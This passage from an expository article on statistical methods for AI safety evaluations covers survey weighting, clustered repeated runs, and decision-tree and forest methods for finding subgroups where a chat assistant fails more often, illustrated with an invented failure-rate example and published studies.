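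If a cell has five test cases and no failures, it adds nothing to the uncertainty calculated with the cell-by-cell formula, even though its true failure rate could be substantial. Multilevel models are one way to get more sensible estimates for such cells.

Hait writes that when the target mix is known in advance, sampling in proportion to it avoids the loss of effective sample size that comes from sampling evenly and reweighting later. In the example, drawing 2,000 requests in proportion to use would have reduced the standard error from 0.57 to 0.36 points. Neyman allocation, the classical best design, takes more cases from cells that are common or variable, in proportion to Wₕ√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) when every test costs the same. It would use about 400 long prompts in other languages instead of 40 and reduce the standard error to 0.32 points.

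Calculating this allocation exactly requires knowing the failure rates beforehand, but a small pilot test can give rough values. Sampling in proportion to use isn't always a good substitute. In one of Hait's simulations, it gave a less precise estimate than sampling every group equally, because it took too few cases from the rarer and more variable groups.

### Trimming large weights

When a few cases have very large weights, analysts sometimes cap them. This is called *trimming*. If the company capped its weights at 3, only the long prompts in other languages would change, and the normalised failure rate would be

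(10 + 10 + 11 + 18) / 1,960 = 2.5%.

Trimming lowers the standard error from 0.57 to 0.49 points. But it also treats these prompts as 6.1% of use when they are really 8%, which lowers the estimate by 0.25 points. Combining this bias with the chance error gives a typical total error of about 0.55 points, hardly better than the 0.57 without trimming.

The bias from trimming can also make a model look safer than it is. Large weights go to the kinds of request that were underrepresented in the test, and if the model fails more often on those, trimming lowers the estimated failure rate. Anyone who trims should also report the untrimmed estimate.

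Evaluators can instead limit the weights before collecting data, by changing which cases enter the test. This introduces no bias, because the weights still match the actual selection probabilities. Hait compared sampling plans for deciding which of two language models was better under three different target mixes at once. A plan that focused on variance allowed weights of up to 2.8 and typically needed 645 paired comparisons, while one that kept every weight at or below 1.43 needed 445. Hait cautions that the reduction depends on the statistical procedure used, which is sensitive to the largest possible weight.

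### Repeated runs and near-copies

All the standard errors so far treat the test cases as independent, but the cases often aren't, because evaluators run the same prompt several times or produce variants from a template.

Suppose the 40 long prompts in other languages were really eight prompts run five times each. The six failures might then come from just two prompts, one that failed every time and another that failed once. For equal-sized clusters, the effective sample size is

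n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are. At ρ = 0, runs of one prompt are no more alike than runs of different prompts, and all 40 cases count. At ρ = 1, every run of a prompt has the same outcome, and the effective size is eight. With ρ = 0.5 it is about 13, and the standard error of the whole corrected failure rate rises from 0.57 to 0.85 points.

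A simple remedy is to average the runs of each prompt and calculate the standard error from the spread of these averages. Near-copies of a prompt should count as the same prompt. With as few as eight prompts, even this standard error is unreliable, and only new prompts would help. More runs of the same eight would show how often the assistant fails on them, but little about how it handles other requests.

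Repeated runs can also distort the failure rate itself. If testers rerun a prompt whenever it fails and count each run as a separate case, failing prompts count for more than the others. The runs of each prompt should therefore together carry the weight of one prompt.

### When the corrected rate is wrong

All of these methods depend on ignorable selection. Leaving out length violated this condition earlier, and grouping different languages together could too. Suppose 30 of the 40 long non-English prompts are in French and 10 are in Yoruba, with three failures in each language. If the two languages are equally common in real use, the failure rate for the cell is 20% instead of 15%, and the population rate is 3.15%.

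Splitting the cell by language would correct the estimate, but the Yoruba rate would then be based on ten cases. Finer cells make it more plausible that selection is ignorable, but each estimate is less precise because it uses fewer cases.

Every kind of case in real use must also have some chance of being in the test, a condition that Pfohl and colleagues call *positivity*. Even a nearly empty cell is a problem. If a cell made up 8% of use but had only one test case, that case would have a weight of 160, and its grade alone would move the estimated failure rate by 8 percentage points.

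Evaluators often merge small cells to avoid this. In the example, merging all the non-English prompts would lower the population estimate to 2.5%, because the weights would no longer correct for their length.

The population shares can be wrong too. A company may take them from last year's traffic, from logs that leave out business customers, or from software that misidentifies languages. If long prompts in other languages were 12% of use, with the extra 4 points taken from short English prompts, the population failure rate would be 3.3%. The error equals the misplaced share multiplied by the difference between the two groups' failure rates, 0.04 × 14 points, or about 0.56 points. The usual standard error doesn't include this error because it treats the shares as exact.

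The correct share also depends on the question. A few heavy users can send a large part of all requests, so a group's share of requests may differ considerably from its share of users. An evaluator who is unsure which mix of groups is right can calculate the failure rate under each plausible one. Any blend of these mixes gives a rate between the lowest and highest results.

### Why weighting changes some subgroup rates and not others

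All the cases in a cell have the same weight, so the weight cancels out of the cell's failure rate. For long prompts in other languages, the weighted failure rate is (6 × 4) / (40 × 4), which is still 15%. Weighting can change the failure rate of a subgroup that spans several cells, because it changes the mix of cells within the subgroup.

| Subgroup | Unweighted failure rate | Weighted failure rate |
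|---|---|---|
| English | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Other languages | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| Short | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Long | 3.6% | 6.1% |
| Other languages and long | 15.0% | 15.0% |

Weighting changes the failure rate for long prompts the most, because only 9% of the long test cases are in other languages, compared with 29% of the long prompts in real use. The gap in failure rate between long and short prompts grows from 2.5 to 4.6 points. The leaves of a decision tree can also span several cells, so their failure rates need weighting whether or not the weights were used to choose the tree's splits.

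### When weighting changes the conclusion

For the overall failure rate, weighting makes a difference of

Σ (Wₕ − sₕ) pₕ,

where sₕ is the cell's share of the test. As before, a wrong mix matters only where failure rates are uneven. In practice the effect can be substantial or negligible.

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, used 4,591 answers from a Pew Research Center survey to predict how people expected AI to affect the world. Each prediction was a set of possible answers meant to contain the person's real answer 90% of the time. Rafe and Das checked how often it did in 12 groups defined by race and education, repeating the analysis with 100 random splits of the data. For their strongest model, survey weights modestly increased the average gap between the best and worst groups, from 0.115 to 0.135, and barely changed overall accuracy.

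Rafe and Das conclude that unweighted evaluation understates differences between groups, and attribute this to weights that count underrepresented groups more heavily. But multiplying the weights of everyone in a group can't change that group's own rate, just as the 15% above stayed at 15%. The change must come from uneven weights within groups. Some of it may be noise, because uneven weights reduce each group's effective sample size, and noisier estimates tend to widen the gap between the highest and lowest of 12 figures. Averaged over all 100 splits, the groups' results differed by only 0.056, so chance clearly contributes a lot to the gap in a single split.

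Rafe and Das's results also suggest being careful about which steps of an analysis use the weights. When they used the weights to set a separate threshold for each group's predictions, the gap grew to 0.177, compared with 0.147 when they set separate thresholds without weights.

Hait found that weighting could change scores without changing rankings. He used published results for 15 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and compared three target mixes of subjects. One gave every subject equal weight, another weighted subjects by their number of questions, and the third doubled the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The best model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scored 79.7%, 79.6% and 77.6% under the three mixes, and all 15 models kept the same rank.

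The best model beat the runner-up in all 57 subjects, so no set of weights could have reversed their order, which makes the stable ranking less surprising. Hait also warns that the three mixes are close variants of each other and provide no evidence about severe differences between a test and real use.

Weighting can change the ranking of models that have different weaknesses. Suppose a second assistant fails on 2% of prompts in every cell of the invented example. It looks worse than the first assistant on the test average (2.0% against 1.7%) but is safer in real use (2.0% against 2.75%). Even if the ranking stayed the same, a company that had promised a failure rate below 2% would wrongly conclude from the test average that the first assistant met that target.

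### Comparing groups on the same mix of cases

Correct weights give the failure rate that each group experiences, but they don't show why the groups differ. Suppose an assistant fails on 1% of everyday requests and 10% of medical requests, whatever the language. If 10% of English requests and 40% of Hindi requests are medical, the failure rates are 1.9% and 4.6%. The Hindi rate is more than twice the English rate only because a larger share of Hindi requests are medical.

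Pfohl and colleagues argue that, even with representative data, the best possible predictor of a yes-or-no outcome generally performs differently across groups, because some groups contain more cases that are hard to predict. A gap in performance is therefore not enough to show that the model serves one group badly.

Their remedy is to compare each group with the whole population after weighting the population to the group's mix of cases. The evaluator picks a control variable V, such as topic, and gives each case the weight P(A = a | V), the probability that a case with that value of V belongs to group a. The statistic is

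Tₐ = (failure rate in group a) − (weighted failure rate in the population).

If Tₐ is close to zero, the mix of V can explain the group's higher failure rate. In the medical example, weighting the population to the Hindi mix of topics gives 4.6%, so Tₐ is zero. The weights are probabilities, so they never exceed 1. Weighting one group directly to another's mix would mean dividing by such probabilities, which can produce extreme weights.

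In the main example, prompt length doesn't explain the gap in failure rates between languages. After survey weighting, the failure rate for prompts in languages other than English is 5.8%. The population rate is 2.7% when adjusted to the same mix of long and short prompts. The difference, Tₐ, is about 3.1 percentage points. This is almost the same as the gap without the length adjustment, because long prompts are about equally common in English and other languages.

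Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on California census records, using models that did not use race or ethnicity. Recorded features such as age, education and occupation explained much of the difference in performance between racial and ethnic groups when the models predicted income, but generally did not explain the difference when they predicted public health insurance.

A Tₐ near zero doesn't rule out a fault in the model. Pfohl and colleagues point out that the comparison doesn't distinguish an unavoidable difference from one caused by a badly fitted model. The assistant might fail on medical requests because its developers gave it too few medical examples, and controlling for topic would hide the effect on Hindi speakers. They recommend reporting the comparison alongside the ordinary group rates. Hindi speakers in the example have a failure rate of 4.6% whatever the explanation.

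### When the target population is unknown

Weights require a description of the target population, which a company may not have before it launches in a new country. The company may also need failure-rate estimates for many customers with different mixes of requests. Kim and colleagues propose an alternative called *universal adaptability*. The evaluator uses the graded test cases to train one model f(x) that predicts the probability of failure from a case's features. Once requests from a new population are available, the evaluator averages the model's predictions over them, without grading the requests or estimating new weights.

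An ordinary accurate predictor isn't enough. A model that predicted 1.7% for every case in the example would match the test average exactly and be badly wrong about long prompts in other languages. Kim and colleagues therefore require the predictions to be *multicalibrated*, which in the form they use means that

|E[c(x)(y − f(x))]| ≤ α

for every function c in a chosen collection. Each c picks out a group of cases or weights them in some way, so the predictions must be right on average for all of these groups and weightings. The training algorithm searches for a c on which the predictions are off, corrects them there and repeats.

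The connection to survey weights takes one step. Let w(x) be the weight that would turn the test mix into the mix of some new population. If selection is ignorable, the error in the predicted failure rate for that population is

E[w(x)(y − f(x))],

with the average taken over the test mix. When w is one of the functions in the collection, this error is at most α. The predictor thus gives a good estimate for a population that the evaluator had never seen during training. If w isn't in the collection, the guarantee is weaker. *HappyMap* (2023) describes the estimate as competitive with the best weighting function the collection contains. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends the theory to give conditions under which the predictions stay approximately multicalibrated in the new population.

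Kim and colleagues report that their method also competed well with propensity weighting in experiments. They were motivated by the problem of applying data from one hospital to patients elsewhere, so their results aren't direct evidence about safety tests.

The guarantee can be loose for rare groups. Long prompts in other languages make up 2% of the test, so an α of 0.1 percentage points allows their predicted failure rate to be wrong by 5 points. For a new population made up mainly of these prompts, the estimate could be wrong by nearly as much. The method still requires ignorable selection, and it can't show how the assistant fails on kinds of request missing from the test.

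## How does a decision tree find the subgroups where a model fails?

A decision tree repeatedly splits the test cases, one feature at a time, to make the failure rates of the resulting groups as different as possible. The evaluator chooses which features the tree may use but doesn't have to specify which combinations matter. Each final group, or *leaf*, has a readable rule, such as "not in English and long".

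### Growing the tree

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Put all the test cases in one group.
2. Try every way of dividing the group in two by a single feature. A yes-or-no feature allows one division, while length in words allows one at every cut point.
3. Score every division and keep the best.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 within each new group until the groups are too small or the tree reaches a maximum depth.

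The standard score is the reduction in variance. With failures coded 1 and passes 0, a group of n cases with failure rate p has a total squared deviation of np(1 − p). Splitting it into a left group and a right group reduces this total by

(n_L n_R / n)(p_L − p_R)².

A split therefore scores well if the gap in failure rates is large and neither group is tiny.

In the invented example, a split by language separates 1,800 English prompts (1.3% failures) from 200 others (5.0%) and scores 0.242. A split by length separates 1,560 short prompts (1.2%) from 440 long ones (3.6%) and scores 0.212. The tree splits on language first because that split scores higher. Within the 200 non-English prompts, a split by length scores 0.5 because it separates a group with a 2.5% failure rate from one with a 15% rate. The same split within the English prompts scores only 0.07.

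The second split's gain is twice the first's. The procedure couldn't account for this when it chose the first split because it is *greedy*, meaning that it chooses each split by its immediate gain alone. It can therefore miss a subgroup completely. In Kearns and colleagues' example, only the combination of race and gender matters, so splitting by either feature alone has zero gain, and a greedy tree has no basis for choosing either split.

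Other algorithms search more widely by optimising the whole tree at once. *Optimal Survival Trees* (2020), a paper about predicting survival times, found that adding noise to the features reduced the accuracy of these trees and greedy trees by about the same amount, so the wider search did not seem to make them more sensitive to noise.

### Pruning the tree

Safety failures are rare, so even a useful split explains little of the variance. In the example, the total squared deviation is 33.4, and the language split removes 0.7% of it. A rule that stopped splitting when the gain fell below 1% would never reach the long non-English prompts.

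The standard algorithm, CART (short for classification and regression trees), therefore grows a tree that is too large and then removes branches. It charges a price α for every leaf and looks for the smaller tree that minimises

(total squared deviation within the leaves) + α × (number of leaves).

Raising α from zero gives a series of smaller and smaller trees. In the example, the length split among English prompts is pruned once α exceeds 0.07. The other two splits together gain 0.742, an average of 0.371 each. Both are pruned once α exceeds 0.371, so a tree with only the language split is not the best choice for any α.

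Cross-validation then sets the penalty on tree size. The evaluator divides the cases into, say, ten parts, grows a tree on nine of them, checks its predictions on the tenth, and repeats this for each part. With 34 failures, each part contains only three or four, so a different random division can lead to a different tree.

### Splitting on the gap in standard errors

A decision tree can use any measure of performance on a single case in place of the failure indicator. In *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining*, Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson (2025) describe fitting an ordinary regression tree to each case's loss, such as the squared difference between a prediction and the outcome. Evaluators can do this with existing software. In a pass-or-fail safety test, the loss is the failure indicator, so this method is the same as the one above.

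Some measures don't exist for single cases, though. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random case with the outcome than to a random case without it, so calculating it requires pairs of cases. An evaluator might want to use it on a filter that scores prompts for harmfulness. Zhang and colleagues' other method, *Prediction Accuracy Subgroup Discovery* (PASD), can handle such measures. It scores each split by

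s = (μ_L − μ_R)² / Var(μ_L − μ_R),

where μ_L and μ_R are the estimated performance in the two groups. In other words, s is the gap measured in standard errors, then squared. If two large groups have the same true performance, s exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. The best of many candidate splits exceeds it more often.

In the example, the gap between languages is 3.7 percentage points with a standard error of 1.57, so s is 5.5. The gap between lengths is only 2.5 points, but its standard error is 0.93, so s is 7.1 and PASD splits on length first. A split by language then scores 4.7 within the long prompts and 1.4 within the short ones.

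PASD prunes the tree by adding up the scores of its splits and subtracting a penalty for each one. It chooses the final tree using either cross-validated prediction error or the cross-validated value of this penalized sum, with the penalty fixed at α′ (4 by default). In the example, a penalty of 4 would keep the split by length and the split by language among long prompts, but not the split among short prompts. This calculation uses the same cases that grew the tree, so it favors keeping splits more than the cross-validated version does.

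When failures are rare, PASD can give a small group a misleadingly high score. If the group happens to contain no failures, its estimated variance is zero, which makes the gap look far more certain than it is. If 20 of the example's 2,000 test cases are drawn at random, there is about a 71% chance that none of them failed. In that case, s for separating them from the other 1,980 is 35, five times the score for length. Setting a large minimum leaf size prevents this, as does estimating a single variance from both groups. The pooled variance would also rank language first again, with a score of 14.5 against 12.7 for length.

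### How well PASD recovers known groups

Zhang and colleagues tested their methods on simulated prediction models whose true errors they knew. They generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases for each of several patterns and counted how often each method used only relevant features and produced the right number of groups.

| True pattern of errors | Regression tree on losses | PASD, tree chosen by prediction error | PASD, tree chosen by the sum of scores |
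|---|---|---|---|
| No differences | 95.2% | 91.5% | 97.8% |
| Errors depend on one feature | 91.3% | 86.4% | 95.7% |
| Errors depend on two features | 4.3% | 7.4% | 3.2% |

In the two-feature setting, the average squared error was 4 when neither feature was present, 5 when only one was, and 8 when both were. Every method usually failed to recover the four groups defined by these features. PASD with the sum of scores made too few splits in 91% of runs, and in most of those runs it left out at least one relevant feature.

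Lowering the penalty for each split to 2 reduced the share of runs with too few splits to 48%, but 43% of runs now had too many splits or used irrelevant features, and only 8.6% produced the correct tree. When there were no real differences, the share of false splits rose from 2.2% to 12.3%. A tree without splits is therefore weak evidence that a model performs equally well for everyone, especially if the problem might lie in a combination of features.

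In their paper's main application, Zhang and colleagues used PASD to evaluate PLCOm2012, a model that predicts a person's six-year risk of lung cancer. They ran it on 48,909 participants in a large screening trial, after excluding people with missing data. The tree could use 11 features, such as age and smoking history, with up to three levels of splits and at least 500 people per leaf. They measured performance by AUC.

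Zhang and colleagues repeated the selection with 1,000 random seeds, and in 70% of cases the chosen tree had no splits. They take this to mean that the AUC, which was 0.68 for the whole group on separate test data, doesn't vary substantially between subgroups. The sample was much larger than in their simulations, which supports their reading. But the AUC requires choosing the tree by the sum of scores, the version that stopped too early most often, so smaller or more complicated differences could still exist.

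PASD found subgroups with very different error rates when it was applied to COMPAS, a score that many American courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The test measured specificity, which is the share of people not rearrested that the score had classed as low risk. The tree selected most often used only age and the number of prior offences. Specificity was around 0.9 for people over 37 with at most three priors and below 0.3 for anyone with 15 or more. Part of this gap is expected, because a score that rises with prior offences will class more people with long records as high risk, including those who don't reoffend.

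### The unfairness tree

A search that tries every cut point tends to pick features with many cut points. A numeric feature with 500 possible cut points has 500 chances to look important by luck, while a yes-or-no feature has one. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, avoid this bias by choosing the feature first and then the cut point. They call the method the *unfairness tree*, though they stress that a difference in performance isn't necessarily unfair.

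Their main version compares a clinical model's predicted risks with what happened to the patients. For patient i, let Yᵢ be the outcome, ŝᵢ the predicted risk and Zᵢⱼ the value of feature j. The test statistic is

Tⱼ = max over z of | Σ Yᵢ 1[Zᵢⱼ ≤ z] / Σ Yᵢ − Σ ŝᵢ 1[Zᵢⱼ ≤ z] / Σ ŝᵢ |.

If patients up to age 60 account for 30% of the deaths a model predicted but 45% of actual deaths, the gap at age 60 is 15 percentage points. T for age is the largest such gap at any age.

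Neher and Wolfson test whether T is larger than chance would produce by shuffling the pairs of outcomes and predictions among the patients 500 times while leaving the features in place. The p-value is based on how many shuffles give a T at least as large as the real one. If the smallest p-value falls below a threshold adjusted for the number of features, the tree splits on the feature with that p-value, at the cut point with the strongest result. Otherwise, it stops splitting that group. This limits false splits within each group of cases but doesn't limit them across the whole tree.

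The statistic does not detect errors that are proportionally the same everywhere. If a model underestimates every patient's risk by 10%, T is about zero for every feature, so evaluators have to check overall accuracy separately.

In medicine, doctors may treat patients whose predicted risk is high, and if the treatment works, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. Neher and Wolfson therefore estimate what would have happened to each patient under a reference treatment. Similarly, if a separate filter blocks some of a chat assistant's responses, users may see fewer failures than the model produces.

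Most safety tests have no predicted risk for each prompt. The general form of Neher and Wolfson's statistic can still be used on these tests if every case gets the same weight in the second term. T then compares a feature's distribution among failures with its distribution among all test cases. In the example, non-English cases make up 29% of failures but 10% of all cases, and long cases make up 47% of failures but 22% of all cases. Both differences have p-values of about 0.001. With only 500 shuffles, random variation in the shuffles would largely determine which p-value came out smaller. An evaluator with 50 candidate features would need many more shuffles anyway, because the adjusted threshold would be 0.001.

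### What the unfairness tree detects

Neher and Wolfson distorted the predictions of a simulated clinical model for people with either of two features, with a further distortion for those who had both. They gave the tree ten features to search, eight of them irrelevant to the distortion, and ran each setting 500 times. With 1,000 patients and moderately correlated features, the results were:

| Distortion | At least one split | Found a responsible feature | Found the combination |
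|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | – | – |
| Small | 11.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Moderate | 35.8% | 24.6% | 2.4% |
| Large | 94.0% | 92.4% | 29.2% |

The false-split rate of 4.8% is close to the intended 5%. The tree reliably detected only the large distortion, which for a person with both features would turn a true risk of 30% into a predicted risk of about 41%. Even then, it usually found a responsible feature without finding the combination. Larger samples made the tree more likely to detect the distortion and to find the combination.

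The tree's detection rate also depended on the type of error. It detected the large distortion in 16.6% of runs when the predictions were wrong only for people who had the outcome, and in 62.6% of runs when they were wrong only for people who did not.

These detection rates would probably be lower for a safety test of the same size, because there would be fewer failures to learn from. A simulated patient with average features had a risk of about 38%, so 1,000 patients provided hundreds of outcomes, while 1,000 prompts with a failure rate of 1.7% would provide 17 failures.

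Neher and Wolfson also applied the method to GUSTO-I, a trial of treatments for heart attacks. They split the data from 30,510 patients into three parts, using 20% to fit six models of the risk of dying within 30 days, 60% to search for subgroups and the remaining 20% to check the results. The models had similar overall AUCs, from 0.78 to 0.82.

The trees nevertheless found large groups for whom predictions were systematically wrong. One widely used type of model underestimated the risk for 5,013 patients outside the United States who had no earlier cardiovascular disease and whose chest pain had taken more than an hour to subside. It overestimated the risk for 5,993 American patients who lacked several signs of a severe heart attack. Most groups were defined by at least three features.

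The trees found different subgroups for different performance measures. They used age, sex, blood pressure and an indicator of heart failure for every measure. For *calibration*, the agreement between predicted and actual risk, they also used the country of enrolment and the location of the heart attack. For *precision*, the share of patients flagged as high risk who died, they also used height and earlier heart attacks. An evaluator who finds subgroups with many harmful answers therefore can't assume that the same subgroups have many needless refusals.

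Results in the separate test data generally agreed well with those from the search, particularly for leaves with at least 50 patients. Neher and Wolfson suggest 50 as a practical minimum for these data. With that minimum, though, no tree could isolate the 40 long non-English prompts in the invented example.

### Near ties and the first split

The searches so far didn't use survey weights, so they looked for differences in the test's mix of cases instead of the mix in real use. Weighted variance reduction uses population shares instead of case counts, and weighted failure rates instead of unweighted ones. For a first split, its score is W_L W_R (p_L − p_R)². The scores below are on different scales, so they can be compared only within a row.

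| Method | Language | Length | First split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance reduction, unweighted | 0.242 | 0.212 | Language |
| Variance reduction, weighted | 0.000407 | 0.000429 | Length |
| PASD, unweighted | 5.5 | 7.1 | Length |

All three methods isolate the long non-English prompts after two splits, although the first row starts with language and the others start with length. The underlying failures are the same, so the first split doesn't show whether the assistant mainly has a language problem or a length problem. Language and length are nearly tied for the first split. One more failure among the 400 long English prompts would reverse the unweighted result, giving 0.252 for length and 0.235 for language. If the company repeated the test with new prompts and the true failure rates were those in the example, unweighted variance reduction would choose language first only about half the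 time.

This instability is a well-known weakness of trees. *Boosted decision trees* (2022), a review for physicists, warns that a small change in the data can produce a drastically different tree. With enough data, the different trees predict about equally well, so a tree's accuracy doesn't show that its splits are the right ones.

Evaluators can measure the instability by growing trees on many random resamples of the test cases. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) distinguishes how often a split uses the same feature from how much its cut point varies once the feature is fixed. If the trees all split on length, but at cut points ranging from 50 to 500 words, evaluators can draw a conclusion about length but not about a particular cut point.

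*Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) compares whole trees, measuring the distance between them to pick the most stable ones from a collection. But a score for the whole tree can hide agreement about the group that matters. Zhang and colleagues compare trees by the share of pairs of cases that both trees put in the same leaf or both separate. In the example, the language-first and length-first trees, each with two splits, agree on only 61% of pairs, even though they contain exactly the same leaf of long non-English prompts. It is therefore more useful to count how often that leaf, or one very close to it, reappears.

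*Optimal Survival Trees* points out that a stable tree can still be inaccurate. A tree with only one split may choose the same split every time, even if the data require three levels. In the example, a one-split tree would never show the 15% failure rate.

Some conditions in a leaf's rule may not help explain the failures. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) reports a search for rules that describe a language model's errors. On LongBench v2, a test of questions about long texts, the search found a group with a 93% error rate, defined by a relatively short text, high overlap between the question and the text, and few names and similar phrases. The paper treats such groups as candidates and warns that a long rule isn't evidence that each of its conditions matters.

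### When a weighted tree gives the right answer

Toth and Eltinge (2011), in *Building Consistent Regression Trees From Complex Sample Data*, worked out when a tree built from an unequal-probability sample approaches the truth as the sample grows. Let h(x) be the true average outcome for cases with features x, and h̃(x) the tree's weighted estimate. They prove that

E[(h̃(x) − h(x))²] → 0

under five conditions on the population and the sample:

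- The average squared outcome stays finite, which is always true when outcomes are 0 or 1.
- The largest weight stays within a fixed multiple of the average weight.
- Pairs of cases enter the sample almost independently, which rules out heavily clustered designs.
- Individual extreme cases have less and less influence on the splits as the leaves grow.
- The population may grow faster than the sample, but the ratio of their sizes has to grow more slowly than the square root of the sample size.

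As the sample grows, each leaf must also cover a narrower range of every feature while containing more cases. The minimum number of cases per leaf must grow faster than the square root of the sample size but more slowly than the sample size itself.

A test set drawn from a company's logs with known selection probabilities could meet these conditions, provided it didn't rely on many variants of a few prompts. Handwritten prompts have no known selection probabilities, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. The theorem also doesn't cover pruning, which most analysts use. When no split reduces the error enough, Toth and Eltinge's own algorithm still divides the group, at the median of the feature it used least recently.

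They illustrated the method with 7,112 American hotels, restaurants and similar workplaces from a government survey, looking for features that predicted average pay. The first two splits produced the same kinds of group with and without weights: large workplaces, small workplaces in old firms and small workplaces in young firms. But "large" meant at least 148 employees without weights and at least 83 with them. Large workplaces were overrepresented in the survey, so the same position in the size ranking meant more employees in the unweighted data. The unweighted tree also estimated higher pay in all three groups.

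To find out which tree was more accurate, Toth and Eltinge treated the 7,112 workplaces as a complete population and grew a reference tree on all of them. They drew 1,000 samples at each of several sizes, from 100 to 1,600, using two sets of unequal selection probabilities. Trees that used the weights came closer to the reference tree's predictions overall and had much less bias.

This is good evidence for using weights to estimate averages, but weaker evidence for using them to find subgroups. The simulation compared predictions, and a tree can predict well with different groups. The comparison also doesn't show how much each step contributed, because the weighted trees used the weights both to choose splits and to calculate leaf averages.

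### Should the search use weights?

The survey weights belong in the leaf estimates. Dagdoug and colleagues describe a tree as a regression with one yes-or-no variable per leaf, and fitting that regression with survey weights gives each leaf's weighted average. If the length-first tree in the example used unweighted failure rates in its leaves, combining the leaves by their true population shares would give a population failure rate of 2.53% instead of 2.75%, because all the short prompts share one leaf and the test has too few non-English prompts among them.

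Whether to weight the cases when choosing splits depends on what the evaluator wants to find. Weighting favors groups that account for large differences in real use. In the example, the two splits that isolate the long non-English prompts remove 4.9% of the weighted variance, compared with 2.2% of the unweighted variance, so pruning is less likely to cut them if the search is weighted. But weighting makes 40 cases count like 160 without adding information, so a few chance failures in an underrepresented cell can also create a convincing split.

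*Distributional Random Forests for Complex Survey Designs* (2025) gives some theoretical support for weighted splitting. Its method scores a split by comparing the weighted distributions of outcomes on the two sides, and the paper proves that this score approaches its population value as the sample grows. When the outcome is pass or fail, the distributions can differ only in their failure rates. The method chooses the splits with one set of cases and estimates the leaves with another.

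Weighting the test to match real use can make rare but severe failures harder to find, because it undoes any deliberate oversampling of dangerous topics. Suppose a dangerous topic makes up 0.1% of real use but 10% of the test, and the failure rate is one percentage point higher on that topic than elsewhere. Suppose also that another feature divides both the test and real use in half, and the failure rates of the two halves differ by only 0.1 points. With weights, splitting on the other feature reduces variance 2.5 times as much as splitting on the dangerous topic, because the topic is so rare in real use. Without weights, splitting on the dangerous topic reduces variance 36 times as much as splitting on the other feature.

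An evaluator can search both with and without weights, then calculate the weighted failure rate of every subgroup found. A subgroup found only in the weighted search may depend on a few heavily weighted cases, and the evaluator can easily check this by counting its unweighted failures. One found only in the unweighted search may be rare in use but still worth fixing if the failures are serious. Searching twice makes it more likely that some subgroup will stand out by chance, so the evaluator has to account for both searches when judging the evidence.

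### Why forests predict better but give no readable groups

A *random forest* averages the predictions of many trees. Each tree uses a random resample of the cases and considers only a random selection of features at each split. *Gradient boosting* also combines many trees but grows them one after another, with each new tree fitted to reduce the errors of the earlier ones.

Averaging many trees reduces the instability of single trees. Zhang and colleagues built forests and boosted models from PASD trees and used them to estimate how large a prediction model's errors would be for different cases. Both were more accurate than a single PASD tree in all 1,000 simulations and, for each of four cancer models, in all 100 random splits of the lung-screening data into training and test sets.

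Forests can use survey weights too. *Design consistent random forest models for data collected from a complex sample* (Toth and McConville) proposes a forest for samples whose selection is related to the outcome. *Learning De-Biased Regression Trees and Forests from Complex Samples* (Nalenz, Rodemann and Augustin, 2024) reports that forests corrected for unequal sampling can be more accurate than forests trained on simple random samples.

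However, a forest predicts a failure rate for each case without putting the case in a group. Two prompts may share a leaf in some trees and not in others, and no short rule describes the result. Some uses don't require groups. Zhang and colleagues used forests to decide how much to rely on each of four simulated models for a given case, and the combination reached an average AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.68 to 0.69 for the separate models. But an engineer who has to fix the failures, or a regulator who has to describe them, needs to know which prompts are affected.

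One solution is to train a forest and then fit a single tree to its predictions, a form of *knowledge distillation*. The evaluator can have the forest label as many artificial cases as needed, and *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree* shows that the tree's best split stabilizes as their number grows. But the extra cases only help the tree copy the forest. If the forest learned about long non-English prompts from 40 real cases, a million artificial ones add no evidence about how often the assistant fails on such prompts.

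## How are subgroups found when the test cases are free text?

A decision tree splits test cases by their features, so someone must first turn each free-text prompt into features. The search can find only the groups that those features describe. For example, if no feature separates medical questions from cooking questions, the tree can't show that the assistant does badly on medical ones.

### Where the features come from

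The simplest features are metadata, such as language, length and number of turns. A program can compute them for every prompt, but its errors tend to follow a pattern. Language detectors do poorly on very short prompts and on prompts that mix languages. If length is measured in tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, the same request is often longer in Yoruba than in English. A cut-off of 200 tokens could therefore class the request as short in English and long in Yoruba, and failures caused by the language could be wrongly attributed to length.

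Metadata doesn't show what a prompt is about, so people or a language model have to label its topic, its intent or the user's apparent age. These labels are guesses. An adult who asks about a child's homework may get the label "teenager", and people with harmful intentions often hide them. A labelling model probably also makes more mistakes in languages that were rare in its training data, where safety failures tend to be more common. People can check the model's labels, but this is slow. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), which studies toxicity classification, tries to save effort by choosing which cases a person should check for membership in a suspected group of errors.

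Clustering text embeddings doesn't require a list of topics. As in MAUVE, an embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and an algorithm groups the prompts with similar numbers. But the similarity the model captures may have little to do with failure. If it mostly reflects topic, the 40 long non-English prompts in the invented example could be scattered across clusters. A cluster of 100 prompts that contained ten of them would have a failure rate of only about 2.8%. Clusters also have no names, so a language model usually reads some of the members and writes a description, which may not fit the rest.

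### How labelling errors hide or create subgroups

Suppose the company has no metadata and relies on a labeller to pick out the 40 long non-English prompts. The labeller misassigns 20% of cases in both directions, whether or not the assistant failed on them. On average, the group it picks out looks like this:

| Cases labelled "long, not in English" | Test cases | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
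| Correctly | 32 | 4.8 | 15.0% |
| Wrongly | 392 | 5.6 | 1.4% |
| All | 424 | 10.4 | 2.5% |

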